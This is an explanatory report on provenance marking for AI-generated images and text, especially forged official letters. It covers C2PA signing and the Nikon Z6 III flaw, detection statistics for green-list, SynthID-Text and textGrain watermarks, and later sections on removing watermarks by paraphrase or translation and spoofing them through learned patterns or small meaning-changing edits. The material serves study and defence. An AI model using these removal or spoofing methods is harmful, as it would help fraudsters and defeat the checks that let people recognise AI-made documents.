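5. When someone checks the file, their software recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and looks up whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority that C2PA trusts.

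The hash has to leave out the part of the file where the manifest will go. C2PA recommends listing only such exceptions and hashing everything else. Listing the parts to include instead turned out to be unsafe, because an attacker could add content outside those parts and the hash would still match. If someone later edits the receipt in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers back to the old version, so the file builds up a history.

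Step 5 depends on the trust list. Anyone can create a key and a certificate in the name of a well-known camera maker, and the signature will be mathematically correct. C2PA therefore keeps a list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for signers, and checking software treats a signature as trusted only if its certificate leads back to one of them. Web browsers use the same arrangement to identify websites. Authorities join the list by meeting C2PA's certificate policy, and a conformance programme assesses the products that sign and check files (C2PA, 2025). A certificate also records how well the product protects its key and its content.

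If a program resizes the picture without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches, and many programs drop the manifest altogether. C2PA addresses this with a soft binding, which is either a watermark or a fingerprint. With a watermark, the company stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier for it in the pixels. Someone who finds the picture without its manifest can extract the identifier, look up the manifest and compare the picture with a fingerprint stored there, in case an attacker copied the watermark from another picture. If there is no watermark, they can search by fingerprint, but this finds near matches that a person should review. Both methods work only if someone has stored the manifest, and C2PA runs no central repository.

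### What platforms do to the marks

Most people see pictures on social media, where their metadata often disappears. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight large platforms. OpenAI had attached Content Credentials to the video, but only YouTube told viewers that AI had made it, and the notice was hard to find.

The same month Indicator published a larger audit. Its staff put up 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. All except Instagram had improved. Whether an image was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform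 and even the device used to upload it.

These audits count labels, so they do not directly measure how much metadata the platforms destroy, because a platform can also miss a mark that is still in the file. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed. Meta AI declared AI origin in an ordinary metadata field and, according to Indicator, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Reliable labelling seems possible when the generator and the platform use the same standard, but they usually do not yet.

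### A valid signature on a false picture

In late August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in its multiple exposure mode and got it to sign an image taken with a different, uncertified camera. He later made it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was correct and came from a real Nikon camera with a real certificate.

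Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would revoke every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why that did not fix the problem. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. More importantly, the available verification tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack forced a tool to check, it rejected the picture.

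The standard provided for revocation, and the code to check for it already existed. The weak points were an improperly secured camera function and a default setting in another party's software. An authority that signs its letters must likewise prevent its key from signing anything it didn't write, and it relies on the recipient's software to detect when it fails to do so.

### When the picture is a letter

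Image marks apply to documents if an image generator draws the whole page. For example, OpenAI's checking page found SynthID in the picture of the joke call-up papers from November 2026. A generated identity card or receipt could carry a mark in the same way.

A picture of a letter is hard to watermark, however. Gowal and colleagues list black-and-white images, sparse drawings and pictures with few or nearly uniform colours among the hard cases, because changes are easier to see there or the mark becomes fragile. They mention that a company can choose not to mark nearly uniform images at all. A page of black type on clean white paper comes close to this. A card with a portrait and a coloured background should be easier to mark, and so should a simulated photograph of a letter on a kitchen table. The detection rates above come from photographs of everyday subjects, so the 99.98% rate may not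 hold for an image of a tax demand.

A screenshot drops the Content Credentials, but the watermark has a good chance of surviving, since Google DeepMind designed SynthID to withstand screenshots, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining SynthID*. However, OpenAI warns that screenshots, cropping and conversion to JPEG can make its signals harder to detect. It advises people to check the original exported file, but the recipient of a forged letter has only the file the forger sent. A bank also cannot easily check every letter that customers submit. OpenAI offers higher limits on its checking service to newsrooms, researchers and regulators, and currently excludes commercial fraud prevention.

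Printing a page and photographing it is harsher on a watermark than editing the file. The printer replaces the pixels with dots of ink, and the camera adds its own angle, lighting and blur. Google's tests concentrated on software edits, so they offer little evidence of how often SynthID would survive this. A watermark can be designed for paper, as StegaStamp was, so that a phone can read it from a printed photograph. But StegaStamp had the most visible flaws in Google's comparison, and flaws are especially easy to see on a white page.

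Even a mark that survives can mislead. Suppose a taxpayer photographs a genuine letter and asks ChatGPT to remove a shadow before sending the picture to an accountant. The edited picture will probably carry OpenAI's watermark. According to OpenAI, a positive result from a watermark check means that one of its tools processed the content, but does not show whether the tool generated the content or how much the tool changed it. The accountant would get the same result if the taxpayer had asked ChatGPT to change the amount due.

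Finally, anyone can remove an image watermark by retyping the document or running the picture through text recognition software. The new file stores characters instead of the original pixels, so none of the watermark remains. Most forgers would not need this step. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a tax demand and pastes it under a copied letterhead never makes a picture of the page, so there is no page image to watermark.

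## Can the wording of a letter or form carry a watermark?

A watermark in the wording stays with the text when it is copied, so it could catch even a fraudster who pastes a chatbot's text under a copied letterhead. But the writer of an official letter has little choice about many of the words. Text watermarks work well on long, freely worded prose but are unreliable on short notices made mostly of standard phrases, and the fields of a form can hardly carry one.

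### Green and red words

Many later methods build on *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The paper's green-list method changes how the software picks.

1. The software hashes the previous token together with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
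2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always gives the same split.
3. The software raises the odds of every green token by a fixed factor, then picks the next token as usual.
4. A detector that has the key repeats the split for each token in a text and counts the green ones. It needs neither the language model nor the prompt, the instructions that the user typed.

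Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures any excess with a z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and G is the number of green ones. γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, so γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number. A z of 4 means that the count is four standard deviations above the number expected by chance. If each token in unmarked text has an independent chance γ of being green, a z of 4 or more occurs about once in 31,600 tests.

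In the strictest version, the software never picks a red token, and 16 tokens are enough for a z of 4. But this version would ban "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was on the red list. The usual version only raises the odds of green tokens, so the model still picks an almost certain word even if it is red. That word provides no evidence of a watermark, because the model would have picked it anyway. A watermark can act only where there is some entropy, which measures how much freedom the writer has in choosing the next token, and after "Barack" there is almost none.

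Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the usual version on about 500 texts of 200 tokens, which a model wrote from the openings of news-style articles. Half the vocabulary was green. The texts contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected without a watermark, giving a z of about 8.4. A z of 4 was reached by 98.4% of the texts. All those that fell short were in the quarter with the least entropy, typically because the model had repeated human text it had memorised.

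### The tournament in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company built into its Gemini chatbots in 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead of a list.

1. The software draws two candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities. Both draws can produce the same token.
2. The secret key and the four preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
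3. The candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

The full version has more rounds, each with its own scores, and the winners of one round meet in the next. A simple detector recomputes the scores of all the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each. The two draws differ half the time, and only then can the scores affect the choice. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins 75% of the time. When the preceding words are different, "overcast" may score higher, so neither word becomes more common overall. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) contrasts the weather example with the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word is right.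 If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99%, the two draws differ only about 2% of the time. One round raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.625 in the weather sentence, but only to 0.505 in the Newton sentence.

Each round also uses up some of the entropy, or freedom of choice, that later rounds need. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) describes how weakening the individual rounds leaves more entropy for the others and makes the text as a whole easier to detect.

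Google tested the tournament on live Gemini traffic by adding the watermark for some users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. The test covered about 20 million responses, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. This is strong evidence that ordinary users do not notice the watermark, but the test did not measure how often the detector is right.

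Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models in August 2026. By December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all its current models and several older ones. OpenAI introduced its own method, textGrain, in October. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on, and the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic offers its detector to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI is starting with researchers, so a person who receives a doubtful letter can't use either detector.

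SynthID-Text also picks a token without the watermark when the four tokens before it repeat a run from earlier in the text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used an open model to try a variant that also counted the prompt as earlier text. Any wording that the model copied from the prompt came out unmarked. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude works this way. If it does, an official who pastes last year's notice into Claude and asks for an update will get back mostly unmarked text.

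### A notice with fixed wording

A simple calculation shows how fixed wording affects a green-list watermark. Half the vocabulary is green (γ = ½). A share f of the tokens are free, meaning the model has a real choice, and 75% of those are green. The rest are fixed wording, such as a quotation from a statute, and half of them are green by chance. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of real letters.

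The expected number of green tokens is 0.75fT + 0.5(1 − f)T, or 0.5T + 0.25fT. Chance alone would give 0.5T, so the excess is 0.25fT. The standard deviation is √(T/4), or ½√T. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives

z = ½ · f · √T

| Share of free tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 | Expected z of a 300-token notice | How often unmarked text scores that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 8.7 | Practically never |
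| A half | 256 | 4.3 | About 1 time in 130,000 |
| A quarter | 1,024 | 2.2 | About 1 time in 66 |
| A tenth | 6,400 | 0.9 | About 1 time in 5 |

A notice of 300 tokens fills less than a page. If a quarter of its tokens are free to vary, a detector that requires a z of 4 will detect the watermark only about 3% of the time. Lowering the threshold to a z of 2.33, which corresponds to a 1% false alarm rate, raises that to about 43%. The formula is also slightly optimistic. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the z-score test produces more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts, and an exact binomial calculation is better if the software builds the green list in a suitable way.

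The required length grows quickly as f falls because f enters the formula directly and T only through its square root. If the share of free tokens halves, the text must be four times as long. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that if this share shrinks faster than 1/√T as texts get longer, no test can reliably separate marked from unmarked text without information on which positions carry the watermark. They were considering human edits, but fixed wording dilutes the evidence in much the same way.

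### Measured results on short and predictable text

Published measurements are consistent with this. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false alarm target. The formula would give that result if about 45% of the tokens were free, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's method is not a green list. If only a quarter were free, the detection rate for passages of that length would be less than a third.

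Google DeepMind has said that its method works on as few as three sentences, according to The Decoder. Three sentences are roughly 64 tokens, so in the example nearly every word would have to be free. Watermarks are much easier to detect in long texts. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text watermark detectors on texts of 1,000 tokens, and each caught at least 97.8% of marked texts at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%.

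Researchers tend to test watermarks on texts long enough to favor detection. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) aims to handle short texts, but the shortest it tests are 300 tokens. A 250-token notice would be too long for the EU code's exemption, but its length alone would not make a watermark in it easy to detect.

In textGrain, the software sorts the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to favour some of them. How strongly it can favour them at each step depends on the entropy there. This leaves some ordinary randomness in place, so the model can still give different answers to the same prompt. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this puts the basic version at a disadvantage on predictable text compared with Gumbel-max, a method Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 in which the key and the preceding words fully determine each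 random choice.

The measure of freedom is 1 minus the probability of the most likely token. In an unedited text of n tokens, Gumbel-max stays detectable until this measure falls to around 1/n, but textGrain fails at around 1/√n. For a 400-token letter, those thresholds would be 1/400 and 1/20. They come from a theorem about very long texts, so the values for a letter show only the scale of the difference.

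### Ignoring the predictable words

A detector could leave fixed wording out of the count so that it doesn't dilute the evidence. In the example, scoring only the free tokens would give z = ½√(fT) instead of ½f√T. The 300-token notice with a quarter of its tokens free would then score 4.3 instead of 2.2, and the length needed for a z of 4 would fall from 1,024 tokens to 256.

*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduced SWEET, a watermarking method for computer code, which has a lot of fixed syntax. SWEET marks and counts only high-entropy tokens, where the model has more freedom to choose. Other researchers have kept all the tokens but given more weight to those with higher entropy.

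The detector has to identify the tokens where the language model had a real choice of words. It can reconstruct a green list with only the key, but to calculate entropy it needs the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt as well as the preceding words. The detector in *Learning to Watermark* (2025) requires the language model, the prompt and the text. It runs the model over the text to measure the entropy at each token, and a small trained network then selects which tokens to count.

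A tax office could supply the prompt for a letter it drafted itself, but the recipient of a forgery cannot, because only the forger knows the prompt. A detector could estimate the entropy from the text alone, but it would sometimes be wrong about which words the model could have varied. Running a large model for every check also costs money, which is why the blogger Goedecke argues that such detectors do not suit the free public service that EU rules will eventually require AI companies to provide.

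Some researchers try to extract more evidence without measuring entropy in the detector. *TTMark* (2026) describes a watermark that works on pairs of tokens, because a pair can leave some freedom even when each token alone leaves little. On predictable text, this raises the z-score by a factor of about √2. The example notice would go from 2.2 to about 3.1, which is still below 4. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents two watermarks for text in which the next token is nearly certain. Both allow stronger detection if the text is distorted more, but in an official notice a changed word can change a legal duty.

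### Forms, translations and edited drafts

Forms are the hardest documents to watermark because the model has to copy the name, date of birth, reference number and sum of money exactly. It can choose practically none of the tokens freely, so even a very long form cannot carry a watermark. The only choices left are about format, such as "3 May" or "03/05", and authorities usually fix those too.

Forcing a watermark into such fields would be dangerous. Suppose a model gives the correct first digit of an amount a probability of 99.9% and one wrong digit 0.1%. In the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software multiplied the odds of green tokens by about 7.4. If the wrong digit is green and the right one red, the wrong digit's probability rises to about 0.7%, so roughly one amount in 140 would be wrong. SynthID-Text does not make errors more common on average, but it leaves almost no evidence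 of the watermark in such fields.

Many offices use AI once to draft a template and use ordinary software to insert the names and sums. Every copy then has nearly the same tokens, so a thousand copies provide barely more evidence of a watermark than one. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests metadata rather than watermarks for sensitive content such as AI-generated medical documents.

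If an official writes a letter in German and has Claude translate it into Turkish, the Turkish version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, but the German original does not. A detector could therefore flag the letter sent to Turkish-speaking residents but not the same letter sent to their German-speaking neighbours.

Light proofreading usually changes too few words to detect. But Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread or formatted it. Anthropic says a positive result cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Whether the detector flags a press release that went through Claude once therefore depends on how much Claude changed.

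Drafts that start with AI lose their watermark as officials edit them. OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80% to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. The drop is steep because the key depends on the preceding words. With four tokens of context, a token gives evidence only if it and the four before it are all intact. If somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Edits that cluster in one paragraph do less damage. A notice edited by a legal department may therefore test negative even if nobody tried to hide the use of AI, and a forger can get the same result by deliberately paraphrasing.

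### False alarms in a mass mailing

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a government sends millions of letters. Suppose a tax office sends 10 million letters a year, all written by clerks. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector would flag 100,000 of them as AI-made. With a threshold of z = 4, it would flag about 320. If banks or suspicious recipients check each letter with the detectors of ten AI companies, each with a 1% false alarm rate, nearly 10% of genuine letters will fail at least one check.

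These figures treat every letter as a separate draw, but letters from one template share nearly all their wording. With a fixed key, the same words always get the same score, so a template that happens to be rich in green tokens will be flagged in almost every copy. At a 1% false-positive rate, an authority with 1,000 templates could expect about ten to be flagged, and one of those might be the annual tax reminder that a million people receive. At a threshold of z = 4, the chance that any of the 1,000 is flagged is about 3%. People told that their tax reminder is AI-made might well ignore it, and they would be less willing to trust either the letter or the detector when a real forgery arrived.

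An AI company picks one key and uses it for everything, but the advertised false alarm rate of a watermark detector is often only an average over all possible keys. Dao and colleagues measured how much the rate varies from key to key. They tested seven text watermark detectors at a nominal rate of 1%, using 1,000 random keys and up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. On the worst collection for the green-list method, the average rate was below 1%, but 14.7% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. The detector flags human writing more often when a key's lists happen to make many common word pairs green.

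Using four preceding tokens instead of one solved this problem on ordinary web text, because longer phrases rarely recur, but did not fully solve it on program code, which is repetitive. Official letters probably behave more like code, since the same appeal notices and payment instructions appear in millions of copies. Dao and colleagues' main comparisons did not include official letters.

SynthID-Text's own detector did worst. It is a trained program with no formula for its false alarm rate, so its operator has to choose a threshold by running it on unmarked examples. Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web pages, and it worked on other web pages from the same collection. On program code, every key failed, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked text. Almost no keys failed on about half of the 12 collections, and almost all failed on the rest. Dao and colleagues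 suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but could not confirm it, and they had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report. An operator could set the threshold on genuine government letters instead, but would have to do this for each kind of letter and repeat it as the wording changed.

For detectors that do have a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold, with an average false alarm rate of 0.0025% over all keys. At most one key in 200 can then have a rate above 0.5%, because more would push the average above 0.0025%. This guarantee holds for any kind of text. In their tests, no key exceeded 1.5% at this threshold. A key at the guarantee's 0.5% limit could still falsely flag 50,000 of 10 million letters. The stricter threshold also detects fewer watermarked texts, especially short ones. Even at 1,000 tokens, the detection rate of GaussMark,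 a watermark built into the model's weights, fell from 99.4% to 89.4%.

The stricter threshold is a z-score of about 4.1, which the 300-token notice in the example would reach less than 3% of the time. A threshold safe enough for mass mailings would therefore miss almost every short AI-drafted notice, whether a fraudster or a tax office sent it.

An authority with access to the detectors could at least test its templates before mailing them and reword any that score too high. One test would cover every copy, because the score depends on the template's wording. The authority would have to test with each company's detector that people use, and test again whenever a company changed its key.

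## How can a text watermark be removed or faked?

A forger who has a chatbot write a tax demand wants the text to test negative for a watermark. A saboteur may want the text of a genuine notice to test positive, so that people dismiss it as a fake. As of 2026, removing a text watermark takes little effort. Faking one from scratch is harder, at least for the kind that Gemini and Claude use, but a saboteur rarely needs to.

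### Models that add no mark

The simplest way to get unmarked text is to use a model that never adds a mark. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer. Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software for such models, but it runs as a separate step while the model picks its tokens, so whoever runs the model can leave it out, as a forger would. Commercial services have not always marked their text either. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, found no reliable evidence of a watermark in text from Gemini 1.5's developer interface, which matched Google's statement that it marked text only in the Gemini app and on the website.

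A developer can instead train the watermark into the model's weights, so that there is no separate watermarking step to skip. But anyone who downloads the weights can change them. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists four common modifications: storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, merging the model with another, and training it further. People make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto a cheaper computer.

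Researchers have made such marks more durable, but not permanent. *OpenStamp* (2026) compares several of them on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, during further training on about 60 million tokens of web text. All of them became harder to detect, though some lasted longer than others. The paper also reports that training a model to follow instructions can leave the mark strong in general text but weaken it in the model's answers to instructions, such as a request to write a tax demand. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that survived every merging method tested, unlike earlier ones.

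Better watermarks in future open models will not affect models that people have already downloaded, and an old, small model is good enough to write a one-page tax demand.

### Rewriting, translating and editing

Some forgers will use a mainstream chatbot and then try to remove its watermark. Two studies measured how well SynthID-Text withstands this. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked six watermarks, with each detector set to a target of 1% false alarms, and used an automated judge to score the quality of the altered texts. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts. It set the threshold separately for each attack to get the best balance between detecting marked texts and avoiding false alarms, so its false alarm rates vary.

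| Change to the SynthID-Text output | Length in tokens | Detected before | Detected after | False alarms after | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrote it once (Li and colleagues) | Up to 256 | 192 of 200 | 14 of the 192 | 1% (target) | Acceptable in 170 of the 178 texts that lost the mark |
| Software swapped selected words (Li and colleagues) | Up to 200 | 191 of 200 | 5 of the 191 | 1% (target) | Acceptable in 49 of the 186 texts that lost the mark |
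| Software replaced up to half the words with synonyms (Han and colleagues) | 200 | 100% | 91% | 3.5% | Not scored |
| Software translated it into Chinese and back (Han and colleagues) | 200 | 100% | 67.5% | 22.5% | Not scored |
| Someone pasted it into ten times as much human text (Han and colleagues) | 200 marked, 2,000 other | 100% | 99.5% | 53% | Marked passage unchanged |

The first row matters most for forged letters, because a forgery has to read well. A single request to rewrite the text removed most marks, and the result usually still read well. These figures come from two open models. On a third model, the same kind of rewriting removed 81% of the SynthID-Text marks. The original green-list watermark lost between 67% and 88% of its marks, depending on the model. Swapping individual words removed even more marks, but the judge rejected most of the resulting texts as badly written.

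Han and colleagues' seemingly reassuring synonym result is hard to compare with the steep drop that OpenAI reports for its own watermark once a quarter of the words have changed. Han and colleagues' software blanked out a word and let a language model fill the gap with the most likely word, which may often have been the original. If so, much less than half of each text changed.

Crude synonym replacement also makes a text visibly worse. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, tested a watermark with a single fixed green list on 100 texts. Replacing up to 30% of the words with dictionary synonyms raised the average number of grammatical errors per text from 3.4 to 30.9. A paraphrasing program produced almost no errors (0.03 per text), and its output scored 0.87 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original.

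Ng and colleagues report that this paraphrasing removed the mark from only 23% of texts, but they counted a mark as removed only if the z-score fell below 0. Unmarked text averages about 0, so a large share of ordinary human writing would also count as marked by that standard. Paraphrasing lowered the average z-score from 8.4 to 0.9, and no paraphrase scored above 3.54, so a detector with the usual threshold of 4 would have missed all 100.

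Early results were better for watermarks. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a green-list watermark could still be detected after GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model rewrote the text. At about 200 tokens, the AUC stayed above 85, down from more than 99.9, and at 600 tokens it stayed above 90. Even when volunteers rewrote texts to remove the mark, the detector could usually find it after about 800 tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to reuse some of the original phrases, so evidence of the watermark builds up over a long text.

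An official notice is rarely long enough for its watermark to be detected after a rewrite. Suppose the watermark favors a "green" half of the vocabulary, and 55% of the tokens are green after the rewrite, compared with 50% by chance. The z-score for a text of T tokens is then 0.1 × √T, so reaching a z-score of 4 takes 1,600 tokens, or about three pages.

SynthID-Text was weaker against paraphrasing than those early watermarks. In December 2024, Jovanović and colleagues ran texts of about 1,000 tokens through an off-the-shelf paraphrasing model, with the detector set to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. More than 90% of the attempts produced a good paraphrase that the detector classified as unmarked, compared with 2% and 26% for two older green-list methods. The biggest difference was SynthID-Text's longer context, which lets one changed word spoil the evidence from several tokens.

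Some 2026 designs do better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) concerns models that add a mark when instructed to. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the AUC for its three kinds of mark was between 80 and 87. Summarising the text and expanding it again lowered the AUC for one kind to 60, which is close to guessing. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for one family of model designs. A single paraphrase reduced detection to 34.9% on one model and 57% on another.

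Translating a text as the last step can remove its watermark almost completely. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested watermarked Chinese answers, averaging about 200 tokens, that a second model translated into English. For three watermarks the AUC fell to between 54 and 67, and the English answers scored no worse on summarising and question answering. The result depends on a translator that adds no watermark of its own. A forger who translates with Claude replaces one company's watermark with another's.

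Office staff mix marked and unmarked text without trying to evade detection. A caseworker may paste one AI-written paragraph into a decision that otherwise uses standard wording. When documents had ten parts human text to one part marked text, Han and colleagues' detector could flag nearly all of them only by also flagging half the unmarked documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a detector that searches the document for the stretch with the highest score. Its AUC stayed above 95 when 150 marked tokens were in a 600-token passage.

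### Is a removal-proof watermark possible?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible. A strong watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the text clearly worse. The proof does not cover weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. The attacker in the proof needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method.

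1. The attacker has a marked answer to some prompt, and a program that makes small random edits.
2. After each edit, a judge compares the new version with the original as an answer to the prompt. The attacker keeps the edit if quality has not dropped and otherwise discards it.
3. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good answers. If the walk goes on long enough to forget where it started, it ends at a more or less random good answer.
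4. Only a small share of good answers can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would flag many texts that the model never wrote. The final text is therefore probably unmarked.

The proof assumes that a reliable judge of quality exists, that the random walk's position stops depending on its starting point within a reasonable time, and that small edits can lead from any good answer to the others without passing through bad ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that better AI models will make these conditions easier to meet. In their experiments, the average z-score of a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the edited ones.

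The attack preserves a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning. A rewritten essay only has to be good enough to get the same grade. A forger needs a letter to keep a particular account number and deadline, which leaves fewer acceptable versions. But this restriction also weakens the watermark. Zhang and colleagues note that if a prompt has only one good answer, a model cannot watermark that answer.

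*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions and found them unrealistic. Even after hundreds of edits, a text kept enough of the original for AI models to tell which of two starting texts it came from, in all 4,555 tests. The best automated judge of quality scored only about 77% against human verdicts, and its mistakes accumulate over many edits. Across three watermarks, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, and 10% when counting only removals where people confirmed that the text was still as good.

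This is a good reply to the claim that random walks are a practical threat. It is little help to a company deploying a watermark today, because Li and colleagues' single rewrite did much better than the random walks, though on shorter texts and with an automated judge. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that these attacks are interesting only if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the watermarked one, because otherwise the attacker would write the text with their own model.

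Zhang and colleagues still think weak watermarks are worth having, since they make it more expensive or inconvenient to produce misinformation or cheat on assignments, and can be used to track exact copies. Their value depends on how often an attacker has to remove the watermark. A student who cheats has to rewrite every essay, but a fraudster can rewrite a false tax demand once and send it to 10,000 people.

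### Learning the pattern

Removing a watermark makes the detector miss a forgery. Spoofing, or planting a false mark, makes it flag text that the AI company's system did not write. One way to spoof a watermark is to collect a large amount of marked text and estimate which words the secret key favours. Researchers at ETH Zurich succeeded in spoofing watermarks about 80% of the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024).

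Jovanović and colleagues had much less success faking SynthID-Text. They report that only 4% of attempts produced a good text that fooled the detector after 30,000 queries to the marked model, and 15% after 90,000. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. An attacker has to learn which words the key makes more likely after each run of four tokens, and any given run rarely recurs. The long context therefore makes SynthID-Text hard to fake but easy to remove, a trade-off that designers can adjust but have not eliminated.

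More recent tests of green-list watermarks gave very uneven results. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the texts forged with one method, although only 47% to 64% also passed the quality check. It accepted 0% to 1% of those forged with the ETH group's method, which had worked well in 2024, so the results depend heavily on the set-up. The detector also recognised only 56% to 80% of the model's real output in these runs, so it accepted the better forgeries more reliably than genuine marked text.

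An attacker can also fake a watermark by training a model on marked text, because the model tends to learn the mark along with the style. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that a model trained this way wrote harmful answers carrying another model's watermark. Half of the answers had watermark scores that unmarked text would reach no more than once in 500 tries. The median answer was 593 tokens long, much longer than most notices. *DITTO* (2025) turns this approach into a deliberate method of false attribution.

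*RLSpoofer* (2026) describes an attack closer to the danger public authorities face. It learns from a limited number of human-written texts paired with watermarked rewrites, then rewrites other text to carry the watermark while staying close to the original meaning. An attacker could use it to reword a genuine notice so that the instructions stay the same but a detector identifies the text as AI-generated.

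Forgeries made by learning to imitate a watermark can sometimes be detected. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, showed that they contain statistical traces that a separate test can find, and Jovanović and colleagues later found similar traces in forged SynthID-Text marks. These tests look for traces of imperfect imitation, so they should not help when the mark itself is real.

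### Changing what a marked text says

An attacker can edit a watermarked text to change its meaning while keeping the watermark, which researchers call piggyback spoofing. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took texts of at most 200 tokens with a green-list watermark and asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each, to make the text inaccurate or reverse its meaning. About 94% of the edited texts still had a z-score above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and to have inaccurate or opposite content. One text described Alan Turing as a British scientist born in 1912. The edits made him an American born in 1950 and left the z-score at 5.98.

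A forged payment demand would need even less editing. The 200-token texts with a green-list watermark described earlier averaged 159.5 green tokens and a z-score of 8.4. If a forger changes one token, such as the amount due, then with this method only that token and the next can turn from green to red, so the z-score falls to 8.1 at worst. The detector still reports, correctly, that almost all of the text came from the AI system.

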